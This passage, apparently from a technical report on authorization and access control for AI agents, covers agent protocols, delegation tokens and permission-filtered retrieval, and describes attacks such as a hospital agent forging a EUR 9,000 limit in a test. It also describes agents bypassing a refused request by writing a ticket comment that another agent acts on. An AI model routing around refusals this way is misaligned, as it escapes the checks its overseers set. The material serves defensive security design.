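But authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules apply only to servers that agents reach over HTTP. A server that communicates with the agent through a local process takes its credentials from its environment, such as a key in the developer's settings. A company that runs its MCP servers this way gets none of the token checks.

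Unlike A2A, MCP's newer extension for long-running tasks doesn't require servers to check who owns a task, according to *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* by the security company Mindgard. If a server relies on the task ID alone, anyone who has the ID can read the result, insert responses or cancel the work. Mindgard advises developers to check the caller's identity on every task request.

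### Finding an agent, contacting it and getting work done

A system needs to make three separate decisions about the development agent, and passing one of them shouldn't imply passing the next.

| Permission | In the slow-report case | What A2A 1.0 requires |
|---|---|---|
| To discover an agent | Reading the database agent's card | The database agent must make a card available, but its publisher can restrict who reads it |
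| To contact it | Sending it a message | The database agent must authenticate each request in the way its card declares |
| To have a request carried out | Getting an index built on the orders table | The database agent must check authorization by its own rules |

Products handle discovery differently. Ghumare advises developers to leave the card public, because new clients can't find an agent whose card requires a token. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* requires a specific permission to read a card. Oracle's *Authentication and Access for A2A* requires clients to log in before they can discover agents, and warns that a client may find an agent that it isn't authorized to use. A2A also allows an agent to have a basic public card and a longer one for authenticated clients. Restricting the card hides information from potential attackers, but it doesn't stop an agent that learned the address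 some other way.

Treating permission to message an agent as permission to have it act is more dangerous, because every agent that can message the database agent then effectively has all of the database agent's authority over the production database.

Syros, Suri and colleagues presented SAGA, a system for controlling contact between agents, at the network security conference NDSS 2026. Users register their agents with a central service, the Provider, along with rules about which other agents may contact them. In the slow-report case, the database team might allow contact only from the reports team's agents. The development agent first asks the Provider for access to the database agent. If the rules allow it, the Provider returns the database agent's contact details and a one-time key.

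The development agent then connects directly to the database agent and presents the key. Both agents use the key to derive a shared secret, and the database agent issues an encrypted token tied to the development agent, with an expiry time and a request limit. The development agent attaches the token to each later message, and the database agent checks it without involving the Provider again. A change to the rules may therefore not affect an agent that already holds a token until the token runs out. Shorter lifetimes reduce this risk but send agents back to the Provider more often.

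Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with agents in different locations, using both local and cloud models. It added little overhead and didn't make the agents worse at their tasks. These results support SAGA as a practical way to decide who may contact an agent. But a token that allows ten requests doesn't restrict what the sender can request, whether that is building an index or deleting a table. The database agent still needs its own rules about which actions each sender may request, and the company has to trust the Provider to apply the contact rules correctly.

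### Decisions the protocols cannot express

Some decisions shouldn't rest with a single agent or its owner. A company might want agents from the database, security and reports teams to agree before anyone copies customer data. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined whether existing protocols can express group decisions of this kind. From organizational theory, research on multi-agent systems and corporate governance standards, they derived six requirements:

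- rules for admitting and removing members
- structured debate
- voting
- a record of minority views
- escalation to a human
- a tamper-evident record of the decision

A comparison of the specifications of MCP, A2A, ACP and two other protocols, as of June 2026, rated each protocol's support for six requirements as supported, partial or absent. Of the 30 ratings, none was "supported", 6 were "partial" and 24 were "absent". No protocol had voting, a record of minority views or escalation to a human. MCP was rated partial for the records that its sessions and tool calls produce, and A2A for membership, since directories can list Agent Cards. ACP was rated partial for membership and debate, because its agents have roles and can propose, reject and counter. All these protocols can carry a vote as ordinary message content, but none defines how to count it or what the result permits.

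Kang and Diponegoro rate human escalation in A2A as "absent", which is too harsh. They define "partial" as meeting some of a requirement, and A2A has a paused state, which they don't discuss, that lets agents pass a decision to a person, though it doesn't specify when they must. They also treat ACP as a separate protocol ten months after it merged into A2A. More importantly, their ratings measure support for collective decisions and reveal little about access control, since a protocol could score zero on all six requirements and still check every credential correctly.

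There is a good case for leaving authorization rules out of a communication protocol. HTTP carries requests to both banks and blogs, and each site decides who may withdraw money or edit a post. A database team and a payroll team also need different rules, and they may need to change them faster than a standards body can publish revisions. A2A likewise leaves each agent to define its own authorization model. Kang and Diponegoro accept that companies can build governance on top of the protocols but worry that each will build an incompatible version.

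This argument works well for the policies themselves, but a policy layer also needs a statement of what the sender is requesting, and A2A has no standard way to provide one. AGNTCY, which has an interest in filling this gap, proposes an extension in which the sender names the skill, action and resource in a structured form. The database agent could then refuse a request to delete a table before starting any work.

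The extension would be safe only if a declaration could narrow the sender's existing permissions but not add to them. Otherwise an agent could gain a permission by claiming to have it. The database agent would also have to compare the declaration with the work it was about to do, in case the sender declared an index and requested something else. In August 2026 the extension was still a proposal. It would be a sensible addition because companies could keep their own policies while using a common way to name the operations those policies cover.

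### Messages that bypass the protocol

A2A and SAGA can control only the messages that agents send through them. Two agents can also communicate through any store that one can write to and the other can read, such as a ticket system, a shared folder, a wiki or a database table. Suppose the database agent's A2A server refuses the development agent's request to index the orders table. The development agent then writes in a ticket comment that the table needs an index. The database agent, which checks open tickets for work, reads the comment and builds the index.

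The ticket system correctly checked that one agent was allowed to write the comment and the other was allowed to read it. Nobody checked whether the development agent was allowed to have an index built, and A2A has no record of the request. Anthropic's incident agent used a similar route when it asked another Claude instance for a code fix over Slack. This can happen without either agent receiving malicious instructions. AGNTCY concludes from OpenAI's August 2026 incident report that an agent with a legitimate goal can find an illegitimate way to reach it.

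Closing every shared store would stop agents from doing much of their ordinary work. A company can instead list the stores that connect its agents and treat each one as a possible communication channel. It also needs an enforcement point at the database, where the index is built. If that point accepts only authenticated requests from an approved principal, the database agent can still learn from a ticket comment that an index would help, but the comment alone can't authorize it to build one.

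## Passing authority from one agent to another

A database that accepts index requests only from approved principals still needs a rule for requests that arrive through several agents. Suppose Maya gives the development agent a task, and the development agent hands part of it to the database agent. With Maya as A0, the development agent as A1 and the database agent as A2, the chain is:

A0 → A1 → A2

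The database agent has to verify both the sender of a request and the authority behind it. The development agent's credential confirms who sent the request, but doesn't show that the request stays within what Maya allowed. A valid record of Maya's permission isn't enough either. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) points out that such a record doesn't authenticate the request that carries it. An agent could copy the record from an earlier task and attach it to its own request.

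### The narrowing rule

Delegation means that one principal gives another the right to act for it, within a scope. Attenuation is the rule that each delegation may narrow the scope it received but never widen it. If Scope(1) is what Maya passes to the development agent and Scope(2) is what the development agent passes to the database agent, the rule for every step is:

Scope(i+1) ⊆ Scope(i)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. If every step obeys the rule, the last agent in a chain of any length can't receive more authority than Maya first gave.

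Suppose Maya lets the development agent read the orders table, so Scope(1) = {read orders}. The agent needs an index, which requires altering the table, so it tries to pass Scope(2) = {read orders, alter orders} to another agent. The delegation fails because Scope(1) doesn't contain "alter orders". The development agent could pass on permission to read only the customer ID column, but a program that compared only names would wrongly refuse, because "read orders.customer_id" isn't listed in Scope(1). The program must know that the column belongs to the table. AC4A handles this by arranging each application's resources in a tree. Agents run by different teams would first have to agree on the tree.

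The index may still be a good idea. If Maya is allowed to alter the table, she can add that permission to the task. Otherwise the database agent can build the index with its own authority, under the database team's rules about who may ask. The delegation chain then no longer limits the change; only those rules do. A company can easily lose the chain's limits by accident. If the database agent checks Maya's delegation carefully but then connects to the database with one all-purpose password, it has the same broad access whatever Maya allowed.

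### What an exchanged token contains

OAuth handles such chains with token exchange, an extension published in 2020 as RFC 8693 (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*). The development agent sends the authorization server two tokens, one representing Maya and one representing itself, and asks for a new token to use with the database agent. The database agent can later exchange that token for one to use at the database. The extension covers both impersonation and delegation. An impersonation token names only Maya, so the database's log would not show the agent. A delegation token names Maya and the agent in separate fields.

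With two further extensions, the token that finally reaches the database might contain these fields:

| Field | Value in the slow-report case | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | Maya | Identifies whose authority the agent is using |
| act (actor) | Database agent | Identifies who is using it now |
| act, nested inside the first | Development agent | Identifies who used it before |
| aud (audience) | Orders database | Limits where the token works |
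| scope | database.read | Names the general kind of access |
| authorization_details | Read the customer ID column of the orders table | Gives the exact permission |
| cnf (confirmation) | Fingerprint of the database agent's public key | Ties the token to a key |
| exp (expiry) | Ten minutes from issue | Ends the permission |

The field for exact permissions comes from Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396). The client sends a structured description with a type, the actions it wants and the resources they concern, instead of a short label such as "database.read". NIST's *Back to the Future* attributes this extension to concern about fixed, coarse scopes. The structure makes the narrowing rule easier to check, because a program can compare the actions and the tables separately. But the standard can't supply one comparison for every service, since whoever defines a type also defines what its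 fields mean. For example, the database team has to write the code that recognizes a column as part of a table.

The key fingerprint comes from Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP, RFC 9449). The agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key. With each request, it signs a short proof that covers the web address, the HTTP method and the time, and the database checks the proof against the fingerprint in the token. A thief who copies the token from a log can't use it without the private key. DPoP protects well against theft, but it doesn't stop a legitimate holder from asking for too much.

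Token exchange does not require a new token to be narrower than the old one. The authorization server issues tokens according to its own policy, so a company gets attenuation only if it configures the server to refuse requests for wider access. Under the standard, the nested actors are informational, and a service should base its access decision on the subject and the current actor.

### Restrictions that a holder can add

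With token exchange, an agent must call the authorization server each time it passes on only part of its authority. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, let the holder add a restriction without that call. They rely on an HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short tag that only someone with the key can produce or check.

Suppose the database has a secret key K and issues a token for the orders table. It starts with an identifier and adds restrictions, each of which uses the previous tag as its key:

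t0 = HMAC(K, identifier)

t1 = HMAC(t0, "table is orders")

t2 = HMAC(t1, "operation is read")

The development agent receives the identifier, the two restrictions and t2, but not K, t0 or t1. To give a helper less access, the agent adds the restriction "column is customer ID" and computes t3 from t2. The helper can't remove that restriction because it would need t2, which can't be computed from t3. When the helper presents the token, the database recomputes the tags from K and checks that every restriction holds. An extra restriction can only rule out more requests, so the design enforces the narrowing rule without comparing scopes.

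Macaroons have two weaknesses in long chains. A plain macaroon doesn't identify who added each restriction, so it is a poor record of delegation. Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that anyone who checks a macaroon must hold the key K and could therefore forge one. Forgery matters little if only the database holds K, since the database already has full control over its own tables. It becomes a serious problem when agents that only pass the request along also hold K.

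### Fifteen attacks and a forged EUR 9,000 limit

Donno and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tested that situation by building an A2A workflow in which four participants handle a healthcare claim. A reimbursement client starts the request. A patient agent writes the authorization, which sets the maximum amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment and permitted action. A hospital agent validates the claim, and an insurance agent makes the final decision.

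They ran this workflow in four configurations, each of which added a layer to the previous one:

| Configuration | Median security processing | Message size |
|---|---|---|
| A2A workflow alone | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| Adds a signed description of the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| Adds a record of the original authorization and the delegation path | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| Adds a signature by each sender on its own request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

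The record in the third configuration contains fingerprints of the authorization details, the path so far, an expiry time and a single-use number. An HMAC protects the record, and all the components that create or check it share one key. In contrast, each participant signs individual requests with its own private key.

All 400 normal runs succeeded. The checks rejected 14 of 15 attack conditions. Request signatures stopped a false sender, altered request text, an altered caller description and an altered authorization record, and a single-use number on each request stopped a replay. Changing any of the five authorization fields failed because the new details did not match the fingerprint in the record. The checks on the record also stopped an unauthorized extra agent, a substituted destination, an expired record and a second use of the same authorization.

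The receiver needs to check separately whether an authorization has already been used, because a new, correctly signed request can carry an old authorization. Without this check, permission to create one replica in the slow-report case could support a fresh request for another. Agents often retry, however, and with single-use records a legitimate retry may fail if the first reply was lost after the receiver marked the authorization as used. Donno and colleagues didn't test recovery from this failure.

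The one attack that passed added the action "approve_reimbursement" to the scope that the patient agent gave the hospital agent. The path checker looked only at which participants appeared, in which order, and whether the path ended at the insurance agent. All of that was still correct. In symbols, where D is the recorded path:

VerifyPath(D) = 1 ⇏ Scope(i+1) ⊆ Scope(i)

The crossed arrow means "does not imply". The path from Maya through the development agent to the database agent is valid whether the development agent passes on permission to read the table or to delete it, so the checker has to compare the scopes to catch the difference. Donno and colleagues tested the path checker in isolation, so this isn't a complete attack. An outsider who changed the scope would also need the shared key to produce a valid tag.

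The hospital agent did have that key, and a separate test gave it a reason to misuse the key. The original authorization allowed at most EUR 120. The hospital agent changed the limit to EUR 9,000, computed a new fingerprint, added its own legitimate step to the path and used the shared key to produce a new tag. It then signed the request with its own private key. The request passed all of the insurance agent's security and application checks.

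The cryptography worked correctly in this test. A valid HMAC shows that someone with the key produced the record, and the design trusted the hospital agent with the key. A macaroon also uses HMAC, but it would have stopped the hospital agent from removing the EUR 120 limit, provided that only the insurer held the original key. Having the patient agent sign the limit would also have worked, because the hospital agent could not have forged the signature.

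A sound chain needs both a signature that protects the original limit and a comparison of limits at each step. With signatures alone, the hospital agent could leave the signed EUR 120 limit in place and append its own signed step with a limit of EUR 9,000, and a checker that looked only at the path would accept it. Comparing limits without an origin signature also fails, because the hospital agent can rewrite both numbers.

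Donno and colleagues chose attacks that matched particular checks, so the count of 14 out of 15 is not a detection rate. When they repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, the same inputs predictably gave the same result. The data were synthetic, and the participants knew the four-party path in advance. The check that caught the extra agent relied on a known list of participants, which may not exist for a software task because development agents often choose helpers while they work. The 5.11-millisecond figure comes from one computer and excludes network traffic and storage, and one run in twenty took longer than 13 milliseconds. The test also did not cover replicated servers, which would have to share their lists of used numbers. These limits do not weaken the EUR 9,000 result, which would follow in any workflow where an intermediary holds the key that protects the original authorization.

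### Delegation chains that each agent signs

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) replaces the shared key with a separate signature for each step. It builds on Biscuit, an existing token format to which holders can append blocks. A verifier needs only public keys to check a Biscuit token, so checking one doesn't confer the power to forge one. An AIP chain has three kinds of block:

| Block | Who signs it | Main contents |
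|---|---|---|
| Authority | The person or system that starts the task | Its identity, the initial scope, a budget, the maximum number of delegations and an expiry time |
| Delegation | The agent that passes on the task | Its own identity, the recipient, the narrowed scope and a stated purpose |
| Completion (optional) | The agent that did the work | A fingerprint of the result, its verification status, the cost and the resources used |

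In the slow-report case, Maya's system signs an authority block that allows reading the orders and customers tables for 30 minutes. The development agent appends a delegation block that names the database agent and allows it to read only the orders table. The block also gives the purpose, "find the cause of the slow report". The service that receives the token checks both signatures and evaluates the restrictions in both blocks. If the development agent had written "alter orders" in its block, the check would fail.

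Prakash overstates the case by calling this narrowing "a cryptographic guarantee, not a runtime policy". Signatures guarantee that nobody has changed the blocks, but software still has to evaluate the restrictions, and Prakash's threat model assumes that the verifier does so honestly. A delegation block can also be valid but unwise. The confused deputy problem recurs if a prompt injection causes the development agent to read orders for an attacker's purposes, because the chain will still show a correct delegation from Maya.

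Narrowing authority along each chain also doesn't limit the total across several chains. An AIP budget caps spending under one token, and the verifier doesn't track spending under other tokens. An agent with a one-dollar budget could therefore give one dollar to each of ten helpers, which could spend ten dollars between them even though every chain obeys Scope(i+1) ⊆ Scope(i). Similarly, if three helpers each receive permission to create one database replica, they can create three. Prakash leaves control of overall spending to the software that runs the agents, which would need to keep a shared count.

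By default, the completion block is evidence only of who reported a result. The database agent could sign a block for an index it never built. AIP lets the delegating agent or an outside party add a signed verification, but doesn't require it.

In Prakash's tests, AIP rejected all 600 attempts across six kinds of attack, including wider scopes, expired tokens and forged ones. Ordinary signed tokens blocked 400 but let through every attempt that exceeded the permitted number of delegations or left the purpose blank. Ordinary tokens have no field for a delegation limit or a purpose, so the comparison mostly confirms that AIP enforces rules that only AIP has. An agent can also pass the purpose check by writing any text. Prakash didn't test AIP against a real OAuth system and lists that comparison as a next step.

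### Whether OAuth is enough

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) argues for building on OAuth. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that needs its own identity, and argues that many new agent protocols reinvent existing mechanisms. New protocols also risk being incompatible with one another. The paper's listed affiliations include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Okta and Ping Identity. Several of these companies sell identity services and would benefit if customers kept using OAuth, but the argument is still strong because companies already run OAuth servers, developers know the common mistakes, and MCP uses it.

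Their draft combines token exchange with several newer mechanisms. One is the transaction token, which a company's server issues for a single transaction and internal services pass along. It might fix the operation as "build an index on customer ID in the orders table". No service in the chain could substitute another table, because none holds the server's signing key. In the NTNU workflow, a server outside the hospital's control could have fixed the EUR 120 limit in the same way. Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model never have access to an agent's credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make it reveal them.

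Prakash accepts that OAuth is the better choice when a person logs in to a service within one organization, but raises three objections to basing agent delegation on it.

Within one company, the development agent, the database agent and the knowledge base can all use the same authorization server. Each company needs its own server, though, and tokens from one work at another only if the companies have arranged this beforehand. Kasselman and colleagues describe a method in which an agent exchanges its token at its own server for a grant, then presents the grant to the other company's server, which must already trust the first. AIP removes the need to connect the servers, because anyone can look up an agent's public key on its company's domain. The database team can tell from a supplier's valid signature which company sent a request, but must still decide whether that company may ask for an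 index.

Token exchange allows nested actors, so Prakash is wrong that exchanged tokens keep no record of the chain. However, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard doesn't define common rules for preserving, extending or validating that chain. Within one company, this can be solved by configuring the server to keep every actor, and the server's log will contain each exchange anyway. The company still has to trust the server's account, because the server signs the tokens and the agents don't sign their individual steps. A company can't assume that another company's server kept the whole chain or recorded it in the expected form, so Prakash's objection holds mainly between companies.

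**A holder can't narrow a token without the server.** This is true of ordinary OAuth tokens, but within one company it is mostly an inconvenience. The extra call lets the server apply current policy and record the delegation, and the delay is small compared with the time agents spend on model calls. Prakash ran a two-agent task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ten times, and it took 2.7 seconds on average, of which AIP accounted for 0.09%. A 50-millisecond call to an authorization server would have added less than 2%. The objection matters more if one agent starts hundreds of short-lived helpers, or if the server goes down. Developers may also be tempted to forward the original token when narrowing it takes extra work, and Kasselman and colleagues rightly treat forwarding it as bad practice. The objection is stronger still between companies, because a contractor's agent may have no account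 at the server that issued its token.

A company whose agents stay inside its own systems has little reason to replace OAuth. It should use delegation rather than impersonation, keep the nested actors in the token, and configure the server to refuse wider scopes. Signed chains such as AIP's are worth the added complexity when agents pass work through organizations that don't share a server, or when the company needs to prove who delegated what without having to trust the server.

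Neither approach gives scopes a common meaning. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 survey by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, lists this as one of two obstacles to enforcing attenuation, along with the lack of a widely deployed token format for verifiable chains. A new format would remove the second obstacle, but a supplier might still take "maintain tables" to include deleting them, while the database team takes it to mean building indexes.

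### Standards work on agent identity

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is also working on agents. By September 2026, its working group on workload identity, WIMSE, had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. An adopted draft is a starting point for the group's work and not a standard.

Otsuka and colleagues criticized an early version because its security section contained only a placeholder. The July version fills in that section, but mostly with references to the security advice in other OAuth documents. It also leaves out of scope how an agent turns a task in ordinary language into a list of permissions, which is often the hardest step for a development agent.

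Several individual drafts are meant to fill the gap in token exchange. Prasad and colleagues propose six ways to record the actors in a chain. Some of these reveal only part of the chain, which could suit a company that doesn't want outsiders to see its internal agents. Kumar (2026) describes narrowed delegation with tokens that only their intended sender can use. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines delegation across several agents with evidence of the user's consent. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it.

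The drafts sometimes define basic fields differently. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, puts the principal who granted the authority in the subject field and the agent using it in the actor field. Fane (2026), in *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)*, puts the receiving agent in the subject field and the agent that delegated to it in the actor field. If the development agent delegated to the database agent under Fane's rules and a service read the token under McGuinness's, the service would treat the database agent as having granted authority to the development agent, even if the token's signature was valid. Companies that exchange such tokens need to agree on the profile as well as the keys.

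NIST's work is at an earlier stage, and it has not yet produced a practical guide that a software team could follow. Booth and colleagues asked industry, among other things, whether an agent's identity should last only for a task and how to issue, replace and cancel its keys. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse listing for a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has published a summary of the comments, now takes feedback continuously, and is planning a project to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents. The direction is fairly clear, because *Back to the Future* recommends building on OAuth and on SPIFFE, a widely used system that gives running software short-lived identities.

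Before choosing a chain format, most companies need to give each agent its own identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as principals with their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. With a shared key, the database can't distinguish the development agent from any other agent in the chain, so it can't compare A1's scope with A0's.

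## Limiting what an agent can retrieve from a knowledge base

A company needs to know which agent is making a request, whether the request is to read something or to change it. When the development agent looks for why the report is slow, some component has to decide its query scope, the part of a shared knowledge base that a given agent may search for a given task. Mistakes in this decision are hard to undo, because nobody can take text back once the model has read it.

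### From a document to the model's input

Most AI systems that answer from company documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant text and gives it to the model along with the question. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the usual steps. Software splits each document into chunks, often a few paragraphs long. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers, and an index stores the vectors. When the development agent asks why the report reads the whole orders table, the system converts the question into a vector, finds the chunks with the nearest vectors, and adds their text to the model's input. A top-20 search returns the 20 nearest chunks.

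Comparing the question with every vector would be slow in a large collection. HNSW, a common index, links each vector to some of its near neighbors, and a search follows these links toward the question. The search usually finds most of the nearest vectors after examining a small part of the collection. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) calls this combination a robust default, because vector search handles paraphrases and keyword search handles exact terms, such as the name of a table. Both searches then need the same permission filter.

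### How an index loses the source's permissions

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) divides the process into six stages: the source, indexing, retrieval, assembly of the model's input, generation and the response. A wiki or shared drive checks who opens a document, but only at the source. To build the index, a company often gives the connector, the program that fetches the documents, a service account that can read everything. If the connector copies only the text, the search service has no record that only four people were allowed to open an incident write-up. The service then becomes a confused deputy, because it can use its own access to return the write-up to anyone who can send it a query.

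The usual remedy is to label each chunk with the roles allowed to read it and check the label on every search. This works only if the labels are right. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) reports a labeling failure in a prototype that routes agents' requests to company knowledge and checks permissions before it delivers anything. The tests used eight invented files from a ten-person consulting firm, covering clients, sales, delivery, human resources (HR) and finance. An agent working for a sales representative, whose role wasn't allowed to read HR or finance files, sent 47 queries.

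Each connector put its own role labels on whatever it fetched. Mouzouni's first configuration, from April 2026, omitted the setting that limits a connector to its own folder, so the sales connector fetched the whole repository and labelled all of it as readable by sales. HR or finance content reached the agent in 38 of the 47 queries, with the HR policy delivered 37 times and the finance budgets 39 times. Every permission check passed because each one correctly compared the sales role with a wrong label.

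| Setup | Queries that leaked, of 47 | Leaked items | Answerable queries that returned a relevant file, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access control | 46 | 87 | 34 |
| Connectors with no folder limit | 38 | 76 | 32 |
| Each connector limited to its folder | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Same limits, with client profiles added to the sales sources | 0 | 0 | 28 |

The files relevant to the other 12 queries were all in HR or finance, so the agent should not have received answers to those queries. Correct limits stopped the leak but exposed a weakness in the prototype, which guesses which department a query concerns. A wrong guess then returned nothing useful, whereas without the limits the connector returned so much of the repository that wrong guesses hardly mattered.

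The faulty configuration leaked in 155 of a larger set of 200 queries. Mouzouni then corrected the labels and compared the prototype with a plain access filter, which searches everything and drops whatever the role isn't allowed to read. Neither leaked anything. When the filter kept its top three results, it found a relevant file for 116 of the 134 answerable queries, against 105 for the prototype. Both returned just under three items per query, about 24% of them relevant, so the prototype's more elaborate routing added little.

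The zeros follow from the setup, since the permission check and the definition of a leak use the same table of roles. The leak rates don't predict what a real company would see either, because the test used only eight files and a crude keyword search, and 153 of the 200 queries were paraphrases of the original 47. But the mistake could happen in any system whose connectors assign the labels.

The leak was also easy to miss. No unauthorized delivery occurred in seven tests of the permission engine, because the tests used labels supplied directly and bypassed the connectors. Mouzouni wrote in the April versions of the paper that a fix had removed the leak, and corrected that claim only in November. A company can better test the whole path by putting a distinctive document in the HR folder and searching for it through a sales agent to see whether it comes back. Labels should also come from the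 source's permissions, not the connector's settings.

### Where to put the filter

Correct labels still leave a choice of when to apply them. The simplest method is to filter after ranking. The system finds the 20 nearest chunks in the whole collection and discards those the agent may not read. Suppose the agent may read 5% of the documents, and permission is independent of relevance. Then each of the 20 chunks has a 5% chance of being readable:

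expected number of permitted results = 20 × 0.05 = 1

chance of no permitted result = 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

More than a third of searches would return nothing, even if a permitted document that answers the question ranks 21st. An agent that gets no results may wrongly conclude that nobody documented the query, and then rewrite it in a way that breaks something. A share of 5% isn't extreme, since *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) simulated four sets of company permissions in which the average share a user could read ranged from 3.6% to 28.5%.

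Permission and relevance are rarely independent in practice. An agent that works for the reports team mostly asks about things the reports team has documented, so it will often do better than it would if they were independent. It will do worse if another team has written most about the subject. For example, the database team's restricted notes on the orders table could fill all 20 places.

Under the same assumption, fetching 90 candidates cuts the chance of no permitted result to about 1%, and fetching 400 yields 20 permitted results on average. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) model the extra search work in the same way in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*. If an agent may read one vector in 20, the search has to fetch about 20 times as many candidates.

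Filtering before or during ranking avoids this waste, because the system ranks only chunks that the agent may read. But an HNSW search finds vectors by following links between neighbors. If it can pass through only one vector in 20, it may get stuck before it reaches the best permitted chunk. Han and colleagues describe two remedies. ACORN gives each vector a longer list of neighbors, and Filtered-DiskANN uses the labels when adding links.

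A company can also build a separate index for each group, so that a search never touches forbidden chunks. This duplicates data, since a document that ten groups may read goes into ten indexes. Zhong and colleagues measured the extra storage using a million rows of Wikipedia text, 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. One index per role took between 3.5 and 7 times the storage of a single index, while one per user took up to 408 times. Their system, HoneyBee, groups roles into overlapping indexes. It answered queries up to six times as fast as a single index with filtering after the search, using 1.4 times the storage. Han and colleagues reported much larger gains from dividing the data more finely, but found that a single filtered index is more efficient when the agent may read most of the collection.

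Permissions also change after the index is built. Suppose the security team restricts the incident write-up at ten in the morning, and the connector refreshes the labels at midnight. A filter that runs before ranking needs labels for the whole collection, so it keeps using the old label for 14 hours. A filter that runs after ranking handles only a few chunks, so it can check each one's current permissions at the source. With separate indexes, software has to remove the document from every index whose group has lost access.

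| Method | Leakage, if labels are correct and current | Recall | Speed and storage | When permissions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before or during ranking | None | High, if the index supports filtered search | Little or no duplication, but a more complex index | Old labels apply until the next refresh |
| Filter after ranking | None reaches the model | Poor if the agent may read little | No duplication, but slow if the agent may read little | Can check the source at once |
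| Separate index per group | None | High | Fast searches, several times the storage | Documents must move between indexes |

For a development agent, which may read only a small part of a company's documents, it is usually best to filter by permission before ranking and then check the final results against current permissions at the source. The second check catches permissions that have just been withdrawn. It won't find documents that the agent has only just gained access to, but missing those is safer than returning documents it may no longer read.

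### Whose permissions set the query scope

Under the intersection rule, the agent may search only what Maya's permissions, its own permissions, the task scope and company policy all allow. Much of the restriction comes from the task scope, because Maya may be able to open years of company documents that the ticket doesn't require, including her own HR file. For the slow report, the task scope might be the reports team's design notes and any write-ups about the orders service.

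Mouzouni's rule is that an agent's permissions must be a strict subset of its user's, so there is always at least one thing the user can do and the agent can't. This is a useful minimum but a weak limit, because an agent that can read everything its user can, but can't delete one particular file, satisfies it. The prototype also doesn't apply the rule to reading. The sales agent's profile listed only client and sales resources, yet 10 of the 147 items the agent received came from the delivery folder, because the search checked the user's role but not the agent's profile.

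A narrow scope can exclude information the agent needs, such as a billing team's note explaining why the slow report's query must include cancelled orders. The strictness should therefore depend on how sensitive the documents are. Letting every development agent search ordinary engineering notes does little harm, but documents that name customers, hold security findings or concern staff should be in scope only if the ticket calls for them. The search service should take the scope from the ticket's recorded fields, not from the model's description of what the task requires, because otherwise the agent could widen its own scope by rewording a query.

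### An agent that keeps searching

A filter limits the results of each search, but an agent can run many searches. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that adds a reasoning model to a company's existing search. Each search call can include up to five queries and return up to ten results for each. The model can then search within a document or read it 1,800 lines at a time. By default, it can continue for 15 rounds. With one search call per round, it could receive up to 750 results (15 × 5 × 10) for a single question before the system removes duplicates, while a person who types one query and reads the first page might see ten.

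The models used much less than this allowance. On a benchmark of long web pages, they averaged 4.5 to 4.8 tool calls per question, which included opening one or two documents. Repeated searching still raised the score for ranking a relevant document first from 8.4% with a single search to 49.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so companies have a good reason to let agents search this way.

The same persistence weakens the protection of obscurity, which companies may not know they rely on. Many documents are open to all staff only because nobody restricted them, and few people ever find them. An agent that rewords its query several times and follows up the results is much more likely to find them, so it reaches more of what its existing permissions allow. In the extreme case of an attack designed to copy a knowledge base, *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports coverage of up to 84.4% within 1,000 queries.

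Suresh and colleagues say their system preserves document access controls, but their benchmarks measured the quality of retrieval and answers, not access control. Access controls also don't limit an agent's retrieval of documents that everyone is allowed to read. A company can therefore narrow the query scope and limit how many different documents an agent may retrieve for one task. The search service should count documents retrieved by the agent and all its helpers toward the same limit.

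### Rows, columns and totals in a database

To answer some questions, such as how many open orders a customer has, an agent has to write and run a database query. Ranking and chunk labels don't help here, because the database computes the answer when the query runs and no document contains it.

Databases such as PostgreSQL offer row-level security for this. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, and the database applies it to each row whenever someone queries the table. As Zhong and colleagues explain, the rule can look up the user's roles and return only the rows those roles may read. This is a strong control for agents because it works however badly the model writes the query. But the database must be able to identify which agent is making the query. If all agents connect through one service account, they all get the same rows. If the table holds vectors, the top-20 problem can also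 return, because the rule may take effect only after the vector search, as it did in Zhong and colleagues' tests.

Row rules can also produce misleading totals. Suppose a customer has 65 open orders and Maya may see 40 of them. The database correctly counts 40, and the agent reports 40 as the total. Ahmed suggests that the system refuse the request, return the permitted part with an explanation, or ask the user to narrow the question. For a development agent, the explanation is essential, because without it the agent may tune a query for a much smaller table than the real one.

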